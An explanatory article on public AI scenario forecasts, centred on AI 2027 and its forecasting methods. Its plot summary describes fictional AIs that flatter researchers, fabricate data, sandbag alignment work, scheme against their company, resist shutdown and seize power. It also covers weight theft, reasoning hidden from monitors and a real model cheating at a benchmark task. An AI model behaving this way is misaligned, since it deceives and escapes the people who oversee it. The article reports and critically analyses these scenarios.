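# Public scenario forecasts of AI risk: how they are made, how they are received and what they communicate

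## What is a scenario forecast of AI, and where did the practice come from?

A scenario forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its authors offer as a prediction, usually with numbers that readers can later check. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. The story begins with the clumsy AI assistants of that year and progresses to machines that outdo people at every task. Near the end, it splits into a catastrophic branch and a more hopeful one. Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the small non-profit that produced the scenario. The group published a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026.

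Much of the argument about AI risk concerns events without precedent. Someone who hears that advanced AI might escape human control can reasonably ask how and in what year that would happen. A scenario forecast is an attempt to answer both questions.

### Forecasts, plans and stories

Most people who forecast AI do something narrower. They give a probability that one event will happen by one date, say a 50 per cent chance that an AI system passes a certain test by 2033. With many such forecasts, anyone can check whether the events given a 50 per cent chance happened about half the time. A scenario is hard to check this way because each added claim lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), that the probability of AI 2027 happening exactly as written was "extremely small". A grader has to split the story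 into separate claims and mark each one, which leaves a good deal to the grader's judgement. Kokotajlo also recommends the narrower kind of forecasting, and told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he sees scenarios as a complement to it.

Classical scenario planning dates from the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. Planners at the oil company Shell adopted the method, and in the early 1970s they presented the firm's managers with several possible futures for the oil market, including one in which the price rose sharply. The purpose is to find a plan that works in any of these futures, so planners in this tradition often attach no probabilities to their scenarios and do not claim to know which one will come true.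 AI 2027, by contrast, follows a single best guess for most of its length. Kokotajlo also describes the future as a branching tree, however, and would like other people to write the other branches, so the difference is partly due to a lack of manpower.

Critics have often called AI 2027 science fiction. Kokotajlo's answer is that forecasters and storytellers work differently. Most stories, he wrote in 2021, "are written backwards": the author has an ending in mind and arranges events to reach it, or wants to entertain or win an argument. A forecaster starts from the present and asks what would really happen next. Kokotajlo had seen people split between these approaches at a workshop run by AI Impacts, a small think tank that he joined in 2019. When the organisers asked for short sketches of the future, some participants, including Kokotajlo, wrote dated timelines, and others wrote a day in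 the life of a character in 2035.

This distinction depends on the writer's intentions, which a reader cannot check, and AI 2027 does not fit it neatly. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, though Kokotajlo says the events stayed as the forecasters had guessed them. AI 2027 also admits in its *Footnotes* to steering the hopeful ending towards a good outcome, which is writing backwards by Kokotajlo's own description. A firmer test is whether the text contains dates and quantities that could turn out to be false. AI 2027 contains many of them, unlike most novels about AI, which contain none.

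### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, so a forecast date for AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. Some forecasters mean a system that can do the job of an AI researcher, and others mean one that can do nearly any job. Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Many forecasters expect superintelligence to follow AGI through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. They call the period between automated AI research and superintelligence "takeoff".

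Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers intended. It can arise because engineers train a large network on examples and rewards and then observe what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In an example Kokotajlo gave in 2021, a company rewards its chatbot for long conversations, and the chatbot learns to stall. People notice and correct that kind of fault, but they fear that a more capable system could have a fault that stays hidden during testing. AI 2027 stresses that a company can write down the goals it wants a system to have and still have no way to check that training has instilled them.

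In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecast of when a given capability will arrive. It is best stated as a probability distribution over dates, but a scenario tells a story, which can show only one date. That date could be the mode, which is the single most likely year, or the median, which is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but forecasts of AGI are lopsided because AGI cannot arrive before today and could arrive decades late or never. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 held the following views (the numbers are invented).

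| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 17% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| After 2035, or never | 25% | |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has as much as 17 per cent. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. This forecaster can therefore truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and that there is less than a 25 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

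*AI 2027* was in much this position. *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The team kept the 2027 date because it was still his mode and because changing the story would have been annoying. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that about four futures in five would go more slowly. This is close to where 2027 falls in the table above. Readers who saw only the title and the story could easily miss this, and on 22 November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's opening to say that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were later.

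### *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo had tried the method before. On 6 August 2021 he posted *What 2026 looks like* on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. ChatGPT would not be released for more than a year, and the best-known language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, did little more than continue text the user had begun. He had few examples to follow. He admired the short "tales of doom" by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but they contained no dates, durations or numbers. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 as its continuation, and repeated the process for later years. He roughly recalled that this took him two months of half-time work. He warned readers that he had made up a lot of the detail and expected events to diverge from it quickly.

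In the story, chatbots catch on in 2022 and 2023. Companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training the largest models and earn the money back within about a year. In 2024 the models stop growing and enthusiasm cools. New factories begin to relieve a chip shortage, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Governments and political campaigns use AI for propaganda on a large scale. By 2025 developers get better results by letting groups of cooperating models, which Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", run for longer before they answer, and an AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. By then hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, economic growth has not changed, and the internet has split into four territories (the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia), each with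 its own censorship and propaganda.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Jonny Spicer, 2025) is the most systematic grading, though Spicer spent only about an hour marking its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, mostly by intuition. His yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong, although the total row in his table gives 8 and 6 for the last two. The share of fully right predictions fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical predictions did better than predictions about society, and where Kokotajlo misjudged what AI could do, he tended to guess too low. Spicer counted among the best predictions that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For comparison, a commenter cited about 3 × 10²⁵ for Grok-2, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

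Kokotajlo went through the whole story with Collier in early 2026. Both thought it had the broad technical sequence right, from models that produce text, to models that write notes to themselves while they work, to agents that use a computer. Working assistants were arriving that year, as he had forecast, and he had underestimated the number of chatbot users, which he now put in the billions. But he had wrongly expected developers to reach agents by training language models on games, when they used coding, mathematics and web-research problems instead. Export controls came in 2022, two years earlier than he had forecast. A Diplomacy-playing AI called Cicero appeared the same year, three years earlier than forecast, though by Kokotajlo's account it matched human players only while they did not know that they faced a machine. The chip shortage did not ease as he had expected. His largest miss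 was the forecast of widespread AI propaganda and a divided internet. He conceded that he was probably wrong there, but added that nobody outside the platforms has good data on how much AI propaganda there is.

There are reasons to be cautious about these grades. Spicer changed several of his scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, an AI 2027 author. Alexander, who wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, is also an AI 2027 author. The graders also disagree. Spicer counted the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive successes, while Collier listed it among the failures, and Kokotajlo agreed with Collier. There is also a selection effect, because people remember this forecast for having done well. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have written one as accurate, but hardly anybody tried, so there is no group of similar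 forecasts to compare his with. The result still seems impressive, because few people in 2021 were describing anything like the industry of 2025.

It is less clear how much this record supports AI 2027, because the 2021 story stopped just before the dramatic part. Kokotajlo later disclosed in a comment on *What 2026 looks like* that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world that year. His median at the time was about 2029, so this story too was set earlier than his median. He suspected that many readers who thought AGI was decades off had accepted the story without noticing where the events were heading. When Collier asked how much the record should raise her confidence in AI 2027, he replied "not zero, but not infinite", because the newer scenario extends fewer years ahead but includes more technological upheavals.

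### Other scenarios before AI 2027

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post, which limited what he could say in public, and the promised sequel did not appear. The next such forecast to attract wide notice was *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee. It argues mainly from trend lines. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used for the largest models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold, and that better algorithms added as much again. Together, these give a tenfold gain every year and a ten-thousandfold gain in four years. On that basis he thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. *AI and Its Consequences*, a later set of forecasts, quotes his description of such a system as a "drop-in remote worker" that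 joins a company like any new employee and can spend weeks finishing a project on its own. He expected an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, and a formal US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

In June 2026, the forum post *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* graded eight of Aschenbrenner's claims. It rated three as on track, including investment growth, which had exceeded his projection. Two were still open, and two were too early to judge. The post rated as wrong his claim that freely downloadable models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead, though at least one reader objected that those models were still well behind. The author disclosed using AI heavily in the research and drafting, so the tally should not carry much weight.

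Aschenbrenner gave dates, but his essay is mostly an argument. Others had written stories. When the AI Futures Project, in *About Us*, offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to AI 2027, it listed three earlier works that would have qualified: *A History of The Future*, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *AI and Leviathan*. Kokotajlo singled out *A History of The Future*, by Rudolf Laine, when he told Sun what he looks for. It goes period by period and covers politics, ordinary people's lives, what the AIs can do and why, and how developers try to keep them aligned. He criticised a contest entry in which life goes on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out of its data centre. Alexander acknowledged that such writers came before AI 2027, and claimed only that it was more detailed and had more published research behind it.

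### Why be so specific?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had spoken of superintelligence and a "glorious future". *AI 2027* opened with the question of what that might look like, and described claims about the future as "often frustratingly vague". Kokotajlo has made the same complaint about *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, which gives no dates and assumes that alignment is already solved.

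On this view, vagueness does harm in two ways. It hides disagreement, because people argue over a "fast" or "slow" takeoff without knowing whether they mean the same thing, whereas two people with dated stories can compare them and find the month where they diverge. Vagueness also lets forecasters skip hard questions. Kokotajlo says he would never have wondered how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings, a theme of his 2021 story, if he had not forced himself to fill in each year. A private scenario he wrote at OpenAI led him to another idea, that companies that fall behind in a race to AGI would suddenly find it in their interest to call for regulation.

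Forecasters who make specific predictions can expect criticism later for the ones they get wrong. Kokotajlo told Sun that he expects 2027 to be "a mess", with parts of the scenario right, parts wrong, and plenty of criticism for the wrong parts. Sun replied that the critics had never written down predictions of their own.

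## What does AI 2027 say, and how was it written?

*AI 2027* mostly follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which sets out to build AI that is good at AI research. Each model helps the staff build the next one sooner. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. Kokotajlo and his co-authors track the pace with a number called the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers only better training methods. The authors attribute about half of all progress to growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast.

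### The story up to October 2027

In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's spending. The agents bungle many tasks and few people use them, though specialised coding agents already save some programmers hours or even days. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on the world's largest network of data centres. Its latest public model, Agent-0, took 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, about fifty times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4.

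In early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50 per cent faster. It knows more facts than any human but fails at simple long tasks, such as a video game it has not played before, and AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 its leader merges the country's AI research into a collective led by DeepCent, and most of China's new chips go to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Late in 2026 OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much to use. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, the stock market has risen 30 per cent over the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

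In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of research. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there, though the tests do not show whether it would try. OpenBrain decides not to release it, but Chinese spies inside the company know about it, and in February they help to steal its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. AI 2027 explains how this might happen. An insider's credentials open about 25 servers, each server leaks about 4 per cent of the file, and the theft takes less than two hours. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

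Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. The first lets a model pass its reasoning forward as long lists of numbers, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese", instead of writing it down in English as earlier models had to. Neuralese could carry more than a thousand times as much information, but people cannot read it. The second is a training cycle. OpenBrain uses a lot of computing power to get better answers from a model, by letting it think longer or running many copies, and trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly. It then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo learned in a similar way.

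In the scenario, OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March 2027. It is the story's first "superhuman coder", able to do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still need computing time and someone still has to choose which are worth running. In July the company releases a smaller version and announces that it has achieved AGI. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres, and diplomats are outlining an arms control treaty that few people in the government want.

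Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is already better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about fifty times human thinking speed, so OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

| Model | Date in the story | Multiplier | Does it have the goals OpenBrain intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 | Unclear; it often tells researchers what they want to hear |
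| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Mostly |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, and 10 by June | No, but it does not plot against the company |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | No, and it secretly works against the company |

The last column follows from how OpenBrain trains its models. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it can reward honesty only where somebody can check the answer. Elsewhere, a model that only appears honest scores as well as an honest one. Agent-3 fabricates data less often with more training, but the staff cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4 develops drives to do research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and it treats the company's rules as an annoying constraint. OpenBrain will let Agent-4 design its successor, so Agent-4 has no need to escape. It plans to give the successor goals that serve its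 own.

The staff then notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks, as would be expected if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity, which *AI 2027* compares loosely to brain scans, also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work. Such probes give false alarms, so the evidence is circumstantial. In its footnotes, *AI 2027* calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such a system at all.

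A whistleblower takes the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. DeepCent is two months behind. At this point the reader chooses between two endings.

### What happens to humanity

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. By November, Agent-4 has built Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains power through ordinary lobbying and office politics, which it does better than any human. The authors chose not to give it the ability to persuade anyone of anything, because they doubt that even a superintelligence could do that and expected readers to doubt it too. December 2027 is probably the last month when people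 could plausibly keep control.

By the end of 2028 AI-run industrial zones are producing a million robots a month, many of them for an arms race with China. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. It is supposed to serve both nations but serves the two AIs instead. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a luxurious basic income. Then humans get in the way of the robots' expansion. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. It breeds human-like creatures that are to people "what corgis are to wolves" and keeps scans of the victims' brains.

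In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they must write to each other in English, and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They question isolated copies about earlier work. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers and contradict each other, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English and has a multiplier of only 20, compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it cannot plot unnoticed, and the staff learn from reading its reasoning which kinds of training instil the right goals. OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028 and a superintelligent one, Safer-4, by April.

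The President has meanwhile forced the other American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. China's AI is misaligned and secretly makes a deal with Safer-4 that betrays its government, and no war breaks out. By 2030 poverty is disappearing, the AIs have organised a bloodless coup that brought elections to China, and people are settling the solar system under a world government that the United States clearly controls.

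Humanity survives in this ending, but ten to twenty executives and officials control the AIs, and the authors leave open whether they ever give up that power. Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, thought the group would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial but still called the outcome "technofeudalism". Rodriguez and Cox, announcing a podcast episode about the sequel, summed up the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The team does not recommend the slowdown branch, which it considers optimistic about how easily engineers could align an AI. It saved its own proposals for *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply.

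### How the team wrote it

The writing of AI 2027 began in January 2024, fifteen months before publication, according to the podcast interview *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, with Dean specialising in chips and security. They wrote one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

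The authors say they were not aiming for any particular ending when they wrote the race ending. They then wrote the slowdown ending from the same branching point, and it went through several versions. This one was harder to write, they say, because they had to find a way out of a situation that was already bad.

Kokotajlo thinks writing out a future exposes contradictions in a person's views. He and Lifland have run sessions in which people spend a couple of hours writing down how they expect AI to develop over the next couple of decades. Several participants listed the advances they expected soon, left a gap of about fifteen years and then put in superintelligence. Once they saw the gap on paper, they could not explain why the last step should take so long, and they moved their dates for superintelligence earlier. This may be a real correction, but it may also reflect a weakness of the method.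 Delays are hard to narrate, so a writer who cannot think of events to fill fifteen years may wrongly conclude that the last step will not take that long.

The team sent drafts to hundreds of people, and more than a hundred commented, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The team was unsure how relations between the great powers would develop in the slowdown ending, so it sent a separate document on that question to people with relevant expertise. It also held whiteboard sessions on single topics, and the forecasting group FutureSearch supplied independent estimates of timelines, takeoff and company revenue. The AI Futures Project thanks Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, among its reviewers, so being thanked does not imply agreement. But many of the other reviewers work on AI safety, and they were probably better able to correct details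 than to challenge assumptions they shared with the team.

### The tabletop exercise

The other main source of ideas was a tabletop exercise, a role-playing game in which participants act as companies, governments and AIs. The team had run it about 25 times when it wrote the scenario's introduction, and about 30 times by mid-April 2025. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

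The game starts at the point in the story, April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the AI's weights and is running its own copy. The designers chose this moment because it is the last one that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think that before then, governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way and no company is likely to have security good enough to stop China. After that, governments will consider extreme moves, and the story could go in many directions.

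*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon Adler spent playing the AI. The dozen people taking part included players acting as the US President and a chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each thirty-minute round covered a few months, and a facilitator from the team guided the play. The AI's abilities grew at the pace set in *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. In other runs, people with government experience played the US government, and technical experts often played the AIs.

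Most games end with superintelligence. The AI follows human intentions in only some games, and governments sometimes fail to react and lose power to the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every game. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. Kokotajlo says the team made the game for itself, to get ideas for the story, and did not expect it to become so popular. Other groups have since borrowed it. *AGI × Animals Wargame*, for example, describes a version for the animal welfare movement, with four rounds in three hours.

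Such a game can reveal possibilities a forecaster had not considered. Someone writing alone has to invent both the President's move and China's reply, and tends to choose a reply that suits the plot. In a game, the reply comes from another person who has different knowledge and a reason to win. The authors also say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing these questions.

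The game is a poor source of probabilities. The designers fix the speed of AI progress in advance, and in Adler's game dice determined the AI's values, so repeated games can't show when superintelligence will arrive or how likely misalignment is. A few world wars in thirty games do not imply a one-in-ten chance of war either, since the count depends on who played and how the facilitator ran the session. Players also settle several months of policy in half an hour and feel little of the pressure that courts, voters and slow bureaucracies put on real officials.

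Adler also said the exercise was limited because he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. This makes the exercise least useful for the later part of the story, which is where the authors most need help.

The results of an older game, *Intelligence Rising*, offer a partial check on the plot of *AI 2027*. Researchers have run it since before the AI Futures Project existed, and it also pits governments and AI companies against each other. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports its developers' finding that the companies generally race each other, stressing safety to governments but often neglecting it internally. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force. OpenBrain and the two governments in *AI 2027* behave in much the same way, which suggests that the plot does not depend on the quirks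 of one team's game. But both games begin by dividing the players into rival teams, which may itself encourage a race, so they are better evidence of how informed people expect governments and companies to behave than of how they will behave.

### How the team presented it to lay readers

Alexander, who rewrote the text, joined as a part-time volunteer in October 2024. His co-authors wrote that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours." The invented company names let the authors describe reckless decisions without accusing a real company. DeepCent, for example, stands in for several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. The story also includes real institutions, such as the Pentagon and the *New York Times*, which make it feel close to the news.

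Lightcone Infrastructure built the website with the team and arranged the material in layers. Readers can read only the story. A dashboard beside it shows the state of the world at each date and changes as the reader scrolls. The *AI 2027* PDF reproduces this dashboard as a small chart in the margin of each chapter. Expandable boxes explain technical ideas such as neuralese, and around a hundred footnotes to the main text give figures and second thoughts. Five research supplements contain the detailed forecasts on timelines, takeoff, computing power, security and AI goals. Frazier, a law scholar who listened to part of the audio version while running, had to rewind some passages but found the scenario far more accessible than many technical reports.

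This arrangement puts many of the qualifications in the lower layers, so someone who reads only the narrative comes away with a firmer prediction than the authors were making. In the story, Agent-4 has almost no concern for what people want, but the authors write in a footnote that it is "quite plausible" that such a system would care about people to some extent. In the box on neuralese, they concede that the first AIs to automate research may still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic.

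AI 2027 says near the top of the page, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The authors say they are not recommending anything, and add in a footnote that they hope the events they depict will not happen. They also wanted to persuade readers. Lifland told Frazier he hoped people would grasp "on a gut level" that something this extreme could really happen, perhaps on a longer timescale. A vivid story can achieve that whether or not its details are accurate, so the scenario's success with readers is not evidence for the forecast.

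AI 2027 warns, in a box at the end of its 2026 section, that everything after that point is much less certain. For 2025 and 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The intelligence explosion begins in 2027, and an early error in the estimated speed-up affects everything that follows. In the story, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing humans at every task within the year. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A second warning, in the October 2027 section, compares forecasting from there on to predicting the moves of a chess player far better than oneself.

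The team offered $100 for any error, at least $250 for an argument that would have led it to write a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. It also offered to bet against people who disagreed with its forecasts. The team judges which arguments have changed its mind, so the scheme works better for factual mistakes than for disagreements about the team's basic assumptions. David Abecassis, who had given feedback on early drafts, wrote an alternative branch, and the team linked to it from its site.

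## How was the arrival date calculated, and does the calculation hold?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain develops its first superhuman coder in March 2027, and the intelligence explosion follows. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the calculation behind this date in *Timelines Forecast*, which also includes separate estimates from FutureSearch. The calculation relies heavily on data from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and where Jurkovic was then a part-time intern.

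The milestone is a superhuman coder, which a company has when 5 per cent of its computing budget could run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to code any experiment in the company's research, but they do not have to decide which experiments are worth running.

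Lifland and Jurkovic built two models of how long this would take. Both leave out wars, pandemics and deliberate slowdowns.

### Extending the time horizon

An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. METR timed people on a set of software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take people an hour has a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour. Its 80 per cent horizon is about a fifth as long, because it succeeds that often only on easier tasks.

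METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* called such a line "a great place for a forecast to start". Horizons are useful to forecasters because tasks can always be made longer, whereas most AI tests stop being informative once a model gets every question right.

The time-horizon model starts from the 80 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, which was 15 minutes. The forecasters differed widely on the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland and Jurkovic agreed that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects at a real company could automate the company's coding, but he raised the requirement on METR's scale to 10 years, with an 80 per cent range from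 one month to 1,200 years. He did so partly because METR's human testers were often new to the code, which made tasks look longer than they would be for a company's own staff. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. He pointed out that the human testers often failed at long tasks and would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outdo people well before its horizon reached years.

They used a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's seven-month trend and a faster pace since 2024, estimated from few data points at about 3.5 months.

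They also had to estimate whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45 per cent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and 10 per cent to growth in which each doubling takes longer. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 50, 40 and 10 per cent. In the superexponential case, they assumed each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last.

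They then made two small adjustments. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they have released.

AI tools should speed up AI research before they can replace the coders, so the forecasters raised the AI R&D progress multiplier gradually through the simulation. It began at about 1.1 and reached 8.5 by the arrival of the superhuman coder in Lifland's version and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. As in the story, the multiplier applied only to algorithmic progress. The forecasters then ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing most of the inputs at random from their ranges, to produce a distribution of dates.

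### An illustrative calculation

A simplified example shows the effect of the growth assumption. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, the target is 167 hours (about a month of full-time work), and the first doubling takes four months. The example leaves out the speed-up from AI tools. Getting from 15 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.4 doublings, or about 38 months if each one takes four months.

If each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Together, n doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months, which in this case is about 25 months. The table also includes a much lower starting point and a much higher target.

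| Start | Target | Doublings | Time if doublings stay at 4 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 167 hours | 9.4 | 38 months | 25 months |
| 15 seconds | 167 hours | 15.3 | 61 months | 32 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (10 working years) | 16.3 | 65 months | 33 months |

In the formula, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total can never exceed 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon is infinite by the end of it. This is why critics said the starting point hardly mattered. Starting with a horizon 60 times shorter delays the exponential forecast by almost two years, but the superexponential one by seven months.

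The target also makes little difference, for the same reason. Lifland's target was about eighty times Jurkovic's, but both forecasters' time-horizon models gave a median arrival date of 2027.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other model, called "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a METR test of tasks that engineers at AI companies commonly do, such as making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI result was about 0.6. The forecasters fitted a curve to estimate when an AI would score 1.5, roughly what they expected of the best human, and got 2026.

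An AI that does well on RE-Bench would still be far from replacing a company's engineers, because the benchmark's tasks are short and self-contained and the AI can check its score as it works. The forecasters listed the abilities it would still lack and estimated how many months each would take to develop at the 2024 pace of progress. Their median estimates are below.

| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
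|---|---|---|---|
| Handle tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The simulation adds up the gaps and then shortens the total to allow for AI tools speeding up research. The forecasters estimated most of the gaps by judgement, and their ranges are wide. Lifland's estimate of the gap for working without clear feedback runs from about three weeks to almost four years.

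*Comments on AI 2027* objects that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people are bad at guessing what a job requires and discover more gaps once an AI has crossed the first ones. A reply on the same page accepts part of this objection but points out that earlier benchmarks were more obviously unlike a programmer's job. The last row of the table is meant to allow for undiscovered gaps, though nobody has a good way to estimate how large that allowance should be.

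### Why did FutureSearch expect a later date?

Each forecaster also gave an overall forecast, adjusting the models' results for politics, the economy and other things the models leave out. The table gives medians, with 80 per cent ranges in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
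| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

None of the overall medians is 2027. The supplement's claim was weaker, that 2027 was one of the most likely years in every model.

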